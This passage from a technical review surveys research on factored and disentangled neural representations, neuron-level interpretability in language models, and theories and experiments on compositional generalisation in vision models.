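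A linear readout can also recover the estimate. A network typically computes each probability by passing a weighted sum of its activity through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ. Applying the inverse of Φ therefore almost cancels the sigmoid and leaves a weighted sum of the activity.

Making the directions for the variables orthogonal requires more tasks. In the simplest case, the network's state consists of the distances, and the direction for each variable, x or y, is a list of how strongly each boundary depends on it. With many random boundaries, the products of matching entries in the two lists largely cancel when summed, so the directions are nearly orthogonal. Vafidis and colleagues call this code disentangled, but in the terms used here it is factored.

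### What the trained networks did

Real networks are not optimal, so Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update their state with each new observation. A fixed random network first scrambled the observations of two hidden variables. They then trained a linear readout on three quadrants of the plane defined by those variables and tested it on the fourth. Across five networks, the median r² in the fourth quadrant was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a readout trained on all four.

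Readouts transferred poorly when there were fewer tasks than hidden variables, and much better once there were as many tasks as variables. In recurrent networks, the directions representing the variables approached right angles to one another only when there were many more tasks than variables. In transformers, they were nearly at right angles as soon as the two numbers were equal.

The experiments also supported the claim about noise. A recurrent network trained on exact observations did not form the flat two-dimensional code. More noise during training improved transfer. Training on three tasks with heavy noise could produce transfer as good as training on twelve with less, even though accuracy on the tasks themselves fell to the low 90s.

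These results concern recombination by the readout. The network had trained on all four quadrants, so the test does not show where it would place a combination it had never received. The encoders of Montero and colleagues misplaced such combinations. The training labels also depend directly on the hidden variables, which gives the network far more supervision than a VAE gets. The proof therefore does not conflict with the impossibility theorem.

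The tasks don't single out x and y either, because random boundaries favour no direction in the hidden plane. And if a code represents x and y along perpendicular directions of equal length, it also represents x+y and x−y along perpendicular directions. Accordingly, individual units in both the recurrent networks and the transformers responded to mixtures of x and y.

### Why a limit on activity favours single units

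Biological neurons can't have negative firing rates, and firing uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that in linear networks these two constraints together favour neurons that each respond to one factor.

Suppose x and y vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and two neurons encode them. Each neuron needs a baseline as large as its most negative signal to keep its activity from going below zero. A neuron that mixes the factors needs a larger baseline, because sometimes both factors take the values that lower its activity most at the same time.

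| | Code (x, y) | Code rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each neuron's signal | −1 to 1 | −1.41 to 1.41 |
| Baseline needed | 1 | 1.41 |
| Variance of each neuron | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Energy (mean squared activity of both) | 2.67 | 4.67 |

Both codes carry the same information with the same variance, but the rotated one uses 75% more energy. The limit on energy therefore favours the code (x, y) even when both factors affect the image equally. The noise in a VAE favours that code only if the factors affect the image by different amounts or the network warps them.

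The argument depends on which combinations of x and y occur in the data. If the blob's positions filled a disc instead of a square, x and y would never both be extreme. Every direction would then have the same range, and the rotated code would be no less efficient than the aligned one. Leaving combinations out of the training data can therefore weaken the pressure to separate factors, even though a network would need separate factors to handle the missing combinations.

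A second theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the factors and must reconstruct them. Whittington and colleagues have since found a counterexample to the published version and corrected it by requiring the code to be a linear function of the factors and fixing the total size of the readout weights. The theorem also requires the mixing to preserve right angles between factors, which holds approximately if a few factors are mixed at random into many observations.

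In one set of experiments, small linear networks learned to transform mixtures of six independent factors. With non-negative activity and penalties on both activity and weights, the networks formed a separate group of units for each factor. Removing any one of these constraints left the factors mixed within units, and a penalty that encouraged sparse activity could not substitute for the constraints. In deeper networks with distorted inputs, the factors stayed mixed in early layers and separated only in later ones.

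The constraints also helped on Shapes3D. VAEs with non-negative means and a penalty on weights generally had higher MIG scores than any of the beta-VAEs in the comparison. These VAEs kept the diagonal posterior, so the experiment shows that the constraints can add to the bias it creates, but doesn't show whether the constraints would work without it.

Many ordinary networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, and many also penalise large weights. Few penalise activity, so the theory covers them only partly. The recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues had ReLUs and still learned mixed units, so non-negativity alone does not prevent mixing.

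### Separate cells for place and for objects

Whittington and colleagues used the same argument to explain why some brain cells specialise. Grid cells in rodents fire according to the animal's location in its surroundings, while object-vector cells fire according to its position relative to an object. The researchers considered a task in which an animal must track its location and approach objects.

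If the objects move between settings, location in the room does not predict location relative to an object, so the theory predicts a separate population of cells for each of these independent factors. If the objects always stay in the same places, one location predicts the other, and the theory allows cells to mix them. This could explain why rewards distort the firing patterns of grid cells in some experiments and not in others. Which variables count as separate factors therefore depends on how the task varies, as it did for the paired arms of the "amoeba" in the 2016 experiments.

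### Five hidden processes in one stream of symbols

Language models train on a different task, predicting the next symbol in a sequence. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three sub-symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The transformer received each combination as a single number from 0 to 431, with nothing to indicate that the number stood for five sub-symbols.

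To predict well, a network has to track how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional state, so a factored code needs 10 dimensions, while a joint code needs 242.

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in the network's activity. This number fell to 11 during training. A joint code would need 135 by the same measure, so the result clearly favours the factored code. The networks were trained without weight decay (the usual penalty on large weights), so weight decay cannot have caused the drop.

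But the main network was only 120 units wide, too narrow to hold the full joint code. Networks of 480 units provide more convincing evidence because they had ample room for that code and gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues tested whether the processes occupied orthogonal subspaces by varying one process at a time while holding the sub-symbols of the other four fixed. They counted the dimensions each process used, then the dimensions of all these activities pooled together. If the subspaces were orthogonal, the separate counts would add up to the pooled count. After training, the separate counts added up to 14 and the pooled count was 12. The overlap between processes fell sharply in the two main dimensions of each, but not in the smaller ones, so the subspaces were only approximately orthogonal.

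The separation began in the embedding, the table that turns each symbol into a vector before the first layer. The embedding had about 12 significant dimensions, the number needed to store the five sub-symbols separately (two for each sub-symbol with three possible values, and three for each with four).

In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each depended on the ones before it, and the network still learned a factored code. The factors only have to be independent once the observed symbols are known.

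### When the factored code predicts worse

Shai and colleagues then broke this condition by replacing some symbols at random, which ties the factors together. Suppose each symbol normally reveals two hidden bits, but with probability one half it is random instead. After the symbol for (1, 1), the probability that both bits are 1 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Each bit separately has a probability of 0.75 of being 1, so treating them as independent would give only 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. A network that tracks the bits separately loses the information that the values the symbol indicates are probably either both right or both wrong.

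The networks first shrank their activity to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, whatever the amount of noise. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions and predicted better. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored codes, even when such codes lose information.

A less specific explanation is that gradient descent often learns the patterns that reduce the loss most before it learns finer corrections. In the example, most of the reduction in loss probably comes from learning how likely each bit is, and a little more comes from learning the link between them. A network that learned the larger effects first would therefore also pass through a factored stage. Distinguishing the two explanations would require data in which the links between factors matter more for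 prediction than the factors themselves.

The result held only partly in recurrent networks. All of them favoured the factored code over the joint one, but in wider networks the activity no longer dropped off clearly after ten dimensions. The experiments measured only the geometry of the code and did not test how well the networks predicted combinations missing from training.

### One skull, two networks

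Factored codes found in small experiments may not appear in every trained network. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) proposed that ordinary training tends to produce the opposite, which they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. (This is a different Kumar from the one who developed DIP-VAE.)

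Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, and recording one hidden unit's activation at every pixel produces an image of what that unit does.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew the chosen pictures and gradually added units. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues copied the architecture of the skull network, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture.

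The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden units differ greatly. In the evolved network, the units become symmetric in early layers, and some correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, irregular patterns fill all 12 hidden layers, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or close one eye, while such changes in the trained network distort the skull in ways that have no clear meaning.

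A rotated code could also look disordered unit by unit, so the researchers examined the main directions of activity instead of single units, and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still appeared disordered. They found the same contrast for two other pictures, and the trained network remained disordered when it used standard ReLUs.

They suspect that the order of learning matters. In the skull's lineage, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull, so later changes built on it. Gradient descent fitted the finished picture from the start. Earlier work by Woolley and Stanley is consistent with this. When the evolutionary algorithm had a fixed target picture and no human guidance, it produced larger networks than Picbreeder had for the same pictures. The fixed target may therefore matter more than gradient descent.

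### How far the skull result reaches

The comparison is convincing evidence that identical outputs can come from very different codes. It is weaker evidence on whether training fails to separate factors, because the training data consisted of one unchanging skull. Mouth width did not vary, so it was not a generative factor in those data, and nothing in training favoured a separate mechanism for it. The evolved network, by contrast, had a long line of varied ancestors that people had selected. Kumar and colleagues recognise that training on many skulls might produce a more unified code, but they leave that experiment to later work.

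This difference may also reconcile their result with the transformer study, which Shai and colleagues present as a reason for optimism about learned representations. The five processes in that study varied freely across the training data, so tracking them separately improved prediction.

For large models, Kumar and colleagues mainly cite inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3, released in 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same kind of sum wrong all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. It could also replace the numbers at given positions in a list, but not the words at given positions in a sentence.

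Such failures suggest that the models did not apply one general procedure in every case, but they do not reveal the internal mechanism. The last pair of tasks also differs in more than the type of item, since replacing words in a sentence can break its grammar. Success would not reveal the mechanism either, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a better model might have unified its mechanisms or might have a separate one for every case. Outputs alone therefore can't refute the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the models.

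Researchers found that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares. Studies of arithmetic in language models likewise found partial rules that apply to certain ranges of numbers.

### A trained penalty for irregular codes

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom had put forward the hypothesis, proposed a remedy in *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026). They train a second network, an autoencoder they call a unified factored organiser, to compress and reconstruct the main network's hidden activity. They train the main network to perform its task while keeping that activity easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct.

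Networks trained with and without the organiser drew nearly identical pictures of a butterfly from Picbreeder, but the hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely in the networks trained with it. This comparison, like the one with the skull, relies on visual judgement.

In a second test, a transformer learned division modulo 97, in which the answer depends on two numbers and wraps round at 97. Networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve the held-out ones, a delay known as grokking. In one run with ordinary weight decay, the transformer fitted the training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the held-out ones. With the best version of the organiser added to weight decay, the median run needed about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the organiser could reduce the number of steps more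 than a hundredfold.

The held-out problems are new pairs of familiar numbers, so solving them requires a form of recombination, though a mild one if the missing pairs are scattered among the training pairs. The step counts also exclude training the autoencoder. More importantly, the organiser rewards activity that is easy to compress, and Kumar and colleagues had stressed that compression and factoring are different. The most compact description of the skull need not have a separate control for its mouth. The speed-up is therefore evidence that regular codes help a network generalise sooner, but it does not yet show that factored codes do.

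### Do neurons in language models match single factors?

The main evidence against single-unit alignment in large networks was that many neurons responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity using a larger set of learned features.

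*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this view is mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Counted this way, roughly 90% of cases in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These preliminary estimates depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to sea voyages in general.

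Better tools and architectures account for part of the change. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by their most generous measure. In the image model InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

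In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's running state, scaled by the neuron's activity. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B pushes the model towards the word "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Facts also remained spread over many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts.

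In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that no single neuron holds everything the model represents about a property such as harmfulness.

### Sparse neurons and joint codes

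In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose neurons are divided into groups called "experts". Only some experts process each token (a word or word fragment). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts increased the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, but some had unrelated roles.

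inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire figure also left out an expert that is always active. With it included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

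In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models route tokens to experts. It is not known whether this also applies to the model Goodfire studied. These results make the neurons look less sparse, but they do not directly test how many serve a single function. The same author has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

Even if the estimate holds, a neuron with one clear meaning need not encode a single factor. A code for the blob could have 4,096 units, one for each position. Each unit would be easy to describe but would depend on both x and y, so the code would be joint. Cammarata reports that the general car neuron in small image models splits into neurons for many specific kinds of car in larger models. These neurons are easy to interpret, but each could represent a particular combination of properties instead of a single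 property such as colour or viewing angle.

Neurons with clear roles are also compatible with the rotated subspaces that Shai and colleagues found. They measured the residual stream, the running state to which every layer adds its output. The basic operations on this state give its individual coordinates little importance, so there is little pressure for factors to align with them. The neurons in the language-model studies lie inside the layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately and makes the units' axes important. A transformer could therefore store factors in orthogonal subspaces that don't align with individual coordinates and still compute with neurons that each have one main role.

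## What recombination requires, in theory and in large vision models, 2023 to 2026

A factored code does not determine how a network will handle a combination of factor values that was absent from training. Suppose a quantity depends on two factors, a and b, each 0 or 1. The training data cover three cases, and the quantity is 1 at (0, 0), 3 at (1, 0) and 4 at (0, 1). If the effects add, changing a from 0 to 1 adds 2 and changing b from 0 to 1 adds 3, so the value at (1, 1) is 6. If they multiply, it is 3 × 4 = 12. Both rules fit the training data, and the code (a, b) is perfectly disentangled under both. To guarantee correct recombination, we therefore have to assume something about how the factors combine, as well as about the code.

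### When the model knows how parts combine

In 2023, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, made the strongest assumption, that the model already has the right rule. They describe the data as the result of two steps:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each function φ_k draws one component, such as a single shape on its own canvas, and the composition function C merges the canvases into one image. They proved that a model which matches the data perfectly on the training combinations also matches it on all the others, under three main conditions:

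1. The model uses the true composition function C.
2. Every configuration of each component occurs somewhere in training.
3. For each configuration, the training images together reveal every part of the component.

If C is addition, changing one component has the same effect whatever the value of the other, so the model can learn that effect from examples with a single value of the other component. In the example above, f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. If the correct rule is to multiply the components but the model adds them, it predicts 6 when the answer is 12. The theorem also covers multiplication, but only if the model multiplies the components.

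The third condition matters when objects overlap. If the front shape hides the same corner of the back shape in every training image, the model cannot learn what that corner looks like.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on images of two shapes, giving each decoder the true position, shape, size and colour of both. In most training sets, one shape kept a standard configuration while the other varied freely. The table gives R², where 1 means the decoder reproduced the images perfectly.

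| Decoder | Training data | R², familiar combinations | R², all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | One shape varies at a time | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Two component networks, merged by a fixed rule | One shape varies at a time | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Same | Some configurations of one shape never occur | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| Same | The shapes overlap too much | 0.867 | 0.589 |

The single network reached 0.931 when its training data covered all combinations, so it had enough capacity. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a version that handled transparency violated the third condition and still scored 0.979.

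In this experiment a component is a whole shape with all its properties, so condition 2 requires every shape to occur in every position, size and colour. The result therefore does not cover the squares that Montero and colleagues left out of the right half of dSprites. To handle those, the model would need a known rule for combining "square" with "right". The theorem also assumes a perfect fit to the training data and gives no bound on the error when the fit is imperfect.

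### When interactions have limited complexity

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, replaced the known rule with a limit on how complex it can be. Their principle is that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts do. A car can move without changing the street around it, but its front half cannot move without its back half. They measure the complexity of an interaction between two latents by its order:

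- **Order 0:** the latents never affect the same pixel.
- **Order 1:** they may affect the same pixel, but their effects add.
- **Order 2:** one latent may also change the effect of the other, but only at a constant rate.

If different concepts interact up to order n at most, the image is a sum of one function per concept, plus a polynomial of degree n or less that mixes them. For two latents and n = 2, each pixel has the form

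f(z₁, z₂) = g(z₁) + h(z₂) + c·z₁z₂.

A small change in z₁ then alters the pixel at the rate g′(z₁) + c·z₂. For any fixed z₁, this rate is a straight line in z₂. Training images that cover a short stretch of the line determine the rest of it, so the model's behaviour on familiar combinations determines its behaviour on new ones.

Brady and colleagues proved two results about models that can reconstruct their training images and whose latent groups interact at order n at most, for n up to 2. First, such a model separates the true concepts if parts of the same concept interact at order n + 1 and some technical conditions hold. Second, the model also handles new combinations of concepts correctly if the limit on interactions holds outside the training data. Earlier theorems about objects that never overlap, or whose images add, are the cases n = 0 and n = 1 respectively.

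This theory does not cover the horizontal and vertical positions of a blob, because each pixel's brightness is a product of two Gaussian curves and its mixed derivatives do not vanish at any order. The guarantee suits separate objects better than properties that jointly determine the same pixels, and networks fail most often on such properties.

Brady and colleagues tested only whether a model separates objects, not whether it recombines them. They trained a transformer autoencoder with a KL term and a penalty on pixels that draw on more than one group of latents. On images of simple shapes, a score for matching groups to objects rose from 80.5 to 93.7 with both, but the KL term alone gave 92.6. On rendered scenes with reflections, the KL term alone did as well as both together (96.6 against 96.5). The penalty helped somewhat to keep other groups from influencing an object's pixels. They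 left open the separate problem of making a decoder obey the limit when it decodes combinations it has never seen.

### What a readout can add up

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, assumed a good representation and asked what a learner does with it. In their representations, the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. The learner is a kernel model, which trains a linear readout on fixed features. Kernel models also approximate very wide networks whose features hardly change during training.

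They proved that such a model answers a new input by adding up values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred in training. With two components, the output for a training pair is

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term lets the model fit any training set. For an unseen pair, that term has no learned value, so only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) remains. The decoder that drew several blobs similarly added up memorised images that matched one coordinate.

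This restriction divides tasks into solvable and unsolvable ones. A model can learn which of two items ranks higher and generalise to new pairs, because it can give each item a score and subtract one from the other, which is still a sum of one term per item. But it can't reliably decide whether the items in a new pair belong to the same class. Let A and B be in one class and D and E in another, and let a positive output mean "same class". The outputs for (A, B) and (D, E) should be positive, and those for (A, E) and (D, B) negative, so the first two should have a positive total and the last two a negative one. If all four pairs are new, however, both totals equal f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(B) + f₂(E), so at least one answer must be wrong, however good the code is.

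The model can do more with three components, because a new triple may contain familiar pairs. For example, a context might determine which of two features decides the answer. If each feature value has occurred in each context, the model can solve the task for new pairs of feature values by summing one value for each pair of context and feature.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

A model can still fail on a task it could solve in principle. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each of two symbols stands for a number from −4 to 4, and the model must output the sum of the two numbers. Training includes only pairs in which at least one number is 0. Suppose 40% of the strength of the model's internal code represents the first symbol, 40% the second, and 20% the particular pair.

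For the training pair (3, 0), the readout must output 3. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and these divide the output among all the features that can contribute to it, in proportion to their strength. The feature for "first symbol is 3" contributes 2, and the feature for the pair (3, 0) contributes 1. The feature for 0 contributes nothing, because the positive and negative numbers paired with it balance out.

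For the new pair (3, 1), the pair features are of no use. The model adds 2 for the first symbol and 0.67 for the second, which gives 2.67 instead of 4. Every new sum shrinks by a third in the same way, although the training fit is perfect. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. If training includes every pair that contains at least one of p numbers, and each symbol has a share S of the code, the model multiplies the correct sum by

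m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

The formula assumes that the p numbers average zero, as the full set does. With S = 0.4, m is 0.67 for p = 1 and 0.89 for p = 4. The leak disappears only if S = 0.5, which leaves nothing for pairs. A disentangled input meets that condition, but the nonlinear layers after it create features for pairs. In the limit of infinite depth, a random ReLU network represents only complete combinations and becomes a lookup table.

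Shortcut bias affects the task in which the context determines which feature decides the answer. Suppose each feature indicates category 1 or 2, and training leaves out every case in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. In context 1, where feature 1 decides, the answer is 1 for two of the three remaining kinds of feature pair. In context 2, where feature 2 decides, the answer is 2 for two of the three. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training data right by answering with the context number, and memorise the rest. This shortcut is always wrong in the omitted cases. The kernel models scored either 0% or 100% on those cases, depending on how strongly the code represented pairs of components relative to single ones.

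Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers on similar tasks, using pictures of digits or everyday objects as the symbols. The networks' outputs could be predicted well by adding the values that the theory allows. Their outputs for new sums shrank towards zero, but less so when training included more pairs. In the hardest version of the context task, accuracy fell below chance. However, the agreement with the theory is qualitative, and a sum can solve these tasks. On other tasks, a network that learns new features during training might escape the theory's restriction.

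The theory may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether disentangling helps. The same representation can succeed or fail depending on which combinations are missing from the training data and on the depth and nonlinearity of the network that takes it as input.

### Codes that survive retraining

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked the reverse question: if a linear readout does recombine concepts correctly, what must the code look like? They start from three requirements:

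- **Divisibility:** the readout has a region of the code space for every combination of values.
- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readout classifies all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

The main theorem concerns k yes-or-no concepts and a readout trained by gradient descent. The permitted sets are either all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. If the three requirements hold, the code is a sum of one vector per concept, and the changes due to different concepts are at right angles. Conversely, a code of this form meets the three requirements in this setting.

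The reasoning for the right angles has three steps:

1. Gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest margin between "yes" and "no".
2. Stability makes this boundary the same for every permitted training set. Changing another concept therefore cannot move a code closer to it or further away.
3. The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the change caused by its own concept. Changes in other concepts run parallel to the boundary, so they are perpendicular to that change too.

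The case of two concepts, x and y, shows how much depends on stability. There are four combinations, and a readout can train on any three of them. Working out the widest-margin boundaries gives these results:

| Code | Is the fourth combination always classified correctly? | Do the boundaries stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | Yes | Yes |
| (x+y, x−y) | Yes | Yes |
| (x, 0.3x+y) | Yes | No |
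| (x, x+y) | No | No |

If training leaves out x = 0, y = 1, the last code places that combination exactly on the boundary for x, so the readout cannot determine x. The slightly skewed code in the third row gives the right answer for every combination even though it is not orthogonal, and only stability rules it out.

Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that exact stability is an idealisation. They also show that codes can allow perfect linear classification without being sums, even as the number of values per concept grows without limit. The word "requires" in their title therefore applies to recombination that is perfect and does not depend on the training set. It also applies to a readout retrained on a fixed encoder, whereas in practice the encoder itself learns from a limited set of combinations.

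The theorem requires the code to be factored but not disentangled, since the rotated code passes every test. The code also needs few dimensions. A linear readout of k concepts needs at least k, however many values each concept has. For example, three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are not enough.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

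Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely large pretrained encoders match this geometry. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. For each concept value, such as "square", they averaged the codes of all images with that value. They then tested how well sums of these averages reproduced the individual codes, after keeping only the directions that a linear readout used and rescaling them to equal variance.

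| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the sums (R²) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Similarity of directions for different concepts (0 = right angle) | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

The pretrained codes are thus closer to orthogonal sums than the random ones, but the sums leave around half of the variance unexplained.

The researchers also trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on combinations left out of training. On all three datasets (dSprites, MPI3D and rendered animals), encoders whose codes were closer to sums gave more accurate readouts. This held when they changed the share of combinations used for training.

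This correlation shows that the measure can help predict which encoder will support recombination. It does not show that making a code more additive would improve accuracy, because a better encoder may represent every property more cleanly and so score higher on both additivity and accuracy. The "unseen" combinations were new only to the readout. The encoders had already trained on huge image collections, and nobody checked which combinations those contained. Testing on a random 10% of combinations is also a mild test, as it was in the study by Xu and colleagues.

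Experiments that change the training data come closer to identifying a cause. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount and diversity of training data separately. Recombination improved when the data covered more concept values and combinations, but not when it only contained more images. Greater coverage also made the codes more additive. Because coverage changed both the code and the accuracy, these experiments still do not isolate the code's effect on accuracy.

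### Which colour belongs to which shape

Binding means keeping track of which colour belongs to which shape when a scene contains several objects. A sum of concepts loses this information, because a red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere both give red + cube + blue + sphere.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP avoids this total loss by representing a scene roughly as a sum of one vector per object. These sums explained 90% of the variance in its codes for captions of two-object scenes, and 75% in its codes for one set of images. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's produced a code that readouts decoded as the edited scene. This explains why a readout trained on images alone, or on text alone, can tell which colour goes with which shape.

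CLIP still fails at matching such scenes with captions. The researchers attribute this to how it builds an object's vector from its concepts. A small network could not reproduce that mapping, which seems to differ from one combination to the next. The image and text encoders may therefore each memorise familiar objects in their own way and produce mismatched vectors for new ones.

Transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on synthetic scenes did bind new combinations of concepts when training covered enough other combinations, so the failure is not inherent in codes of this type. In these models, the vector for an object depended on products of its concepts as well as on sums. Additive codes are therefore enough to recognise which concepts are present, but combining those concepts into objects requires some form of multiplication, just as drawing a blob from its two coordinates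 does.

### Five thousand vision models

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (November 2025) examined networks trained directly on factor labels, varying a similarity index c, the smallest number of factor values that a test image may share with its closest training image. Suppose the factors are shape, size and colour. With c = 2, a small blue cube may be new, but small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects have all occurred in training. With c = 1, some of those pairs are also new. With c = 0, the test requires extrapolation.

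The study trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets, keeping the amount and variety of training data the same for every c. Almost all the models were perfect on familiar combinations, but none extrapolated properly. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models also scored close to 100% when c was 2 or more, but did poorly when c was 1. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network if they use different values of c.

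Models pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, generally did worse after fine-tuning than models trained from scratch. Training for up to 240 times as long did not help. Using a separate network for each factor worked best, raising accuracy by an average of 21 points over the best ordinary architecture, but it multiplies the number of parameters.

The paper's attribute-invariant networks are a compromise that uses fewer parameters. Each factor has its own first layer and its own final classifier, and all factors share the layers in between. The error in predicting colour, for example, never changes the first layer for shape. The table compares these networks with an ordinary ResNet-18 on unseen combinations. An answer counts as correct only if every factor is right.

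| | Ordinary network | Attribute-invariant network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle images) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Extra parameters | none | 6.4% to 16% | 300% to 600% |

The average gain over the ordinary network was 23 points across all six datasets, but ranged from 10 to 55 points on the four shown here. Strict scoring makes accuracy look low, since a model that gets each of five factors right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59% of the time.

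The design encourages separation but does not guarantee it. If most cubes in training are blue, the first layer for shape can still learn to use blueness as a clue. The method also needs labels for every factor. Still, the comparison is fairly direct evidence that processing factors separately can help, because the networks were otherwise similar and had nearly the same number of parameters.

### Readouts with a place for each part

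Two studies from August 2026 built the structure of the problem into the readout, the part of the model that reads the code. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Support×Operation Factorization*, kept DINOv3 frozen and compared its codes for an image before and after an edit. Each edit changed one of three regions in one of three ways, for instance by shifting the hue of the floor. The readout trained on eight of the nine combinations and had to identify the ninth. For each region, it estimated how much the region had changed and the type of change, then multiplied the two estimates.

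| Readout and features | Shapes3D | Photographs (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured readout, told which region and edit each label means | 0.874 | 0.799 |
| Structured readout, given only a label for each combination | 0.769 | 0.762 |
| Attention readout without this structure | 0.160 | 0.117 |
| Small neural network | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| Structured readout on a random encoder | not reported | 0.573 |
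| Structured readout on raw pixels | not reported | 0.503 |

The small neural network scored below the 0.111 expected from guessing, presumably because it kept choosing combinations it had seen. The structured readout reached 0.503 on photographs from pixels alone, so much of the success comes from the readout's design and the rest from the pretrained encoder.

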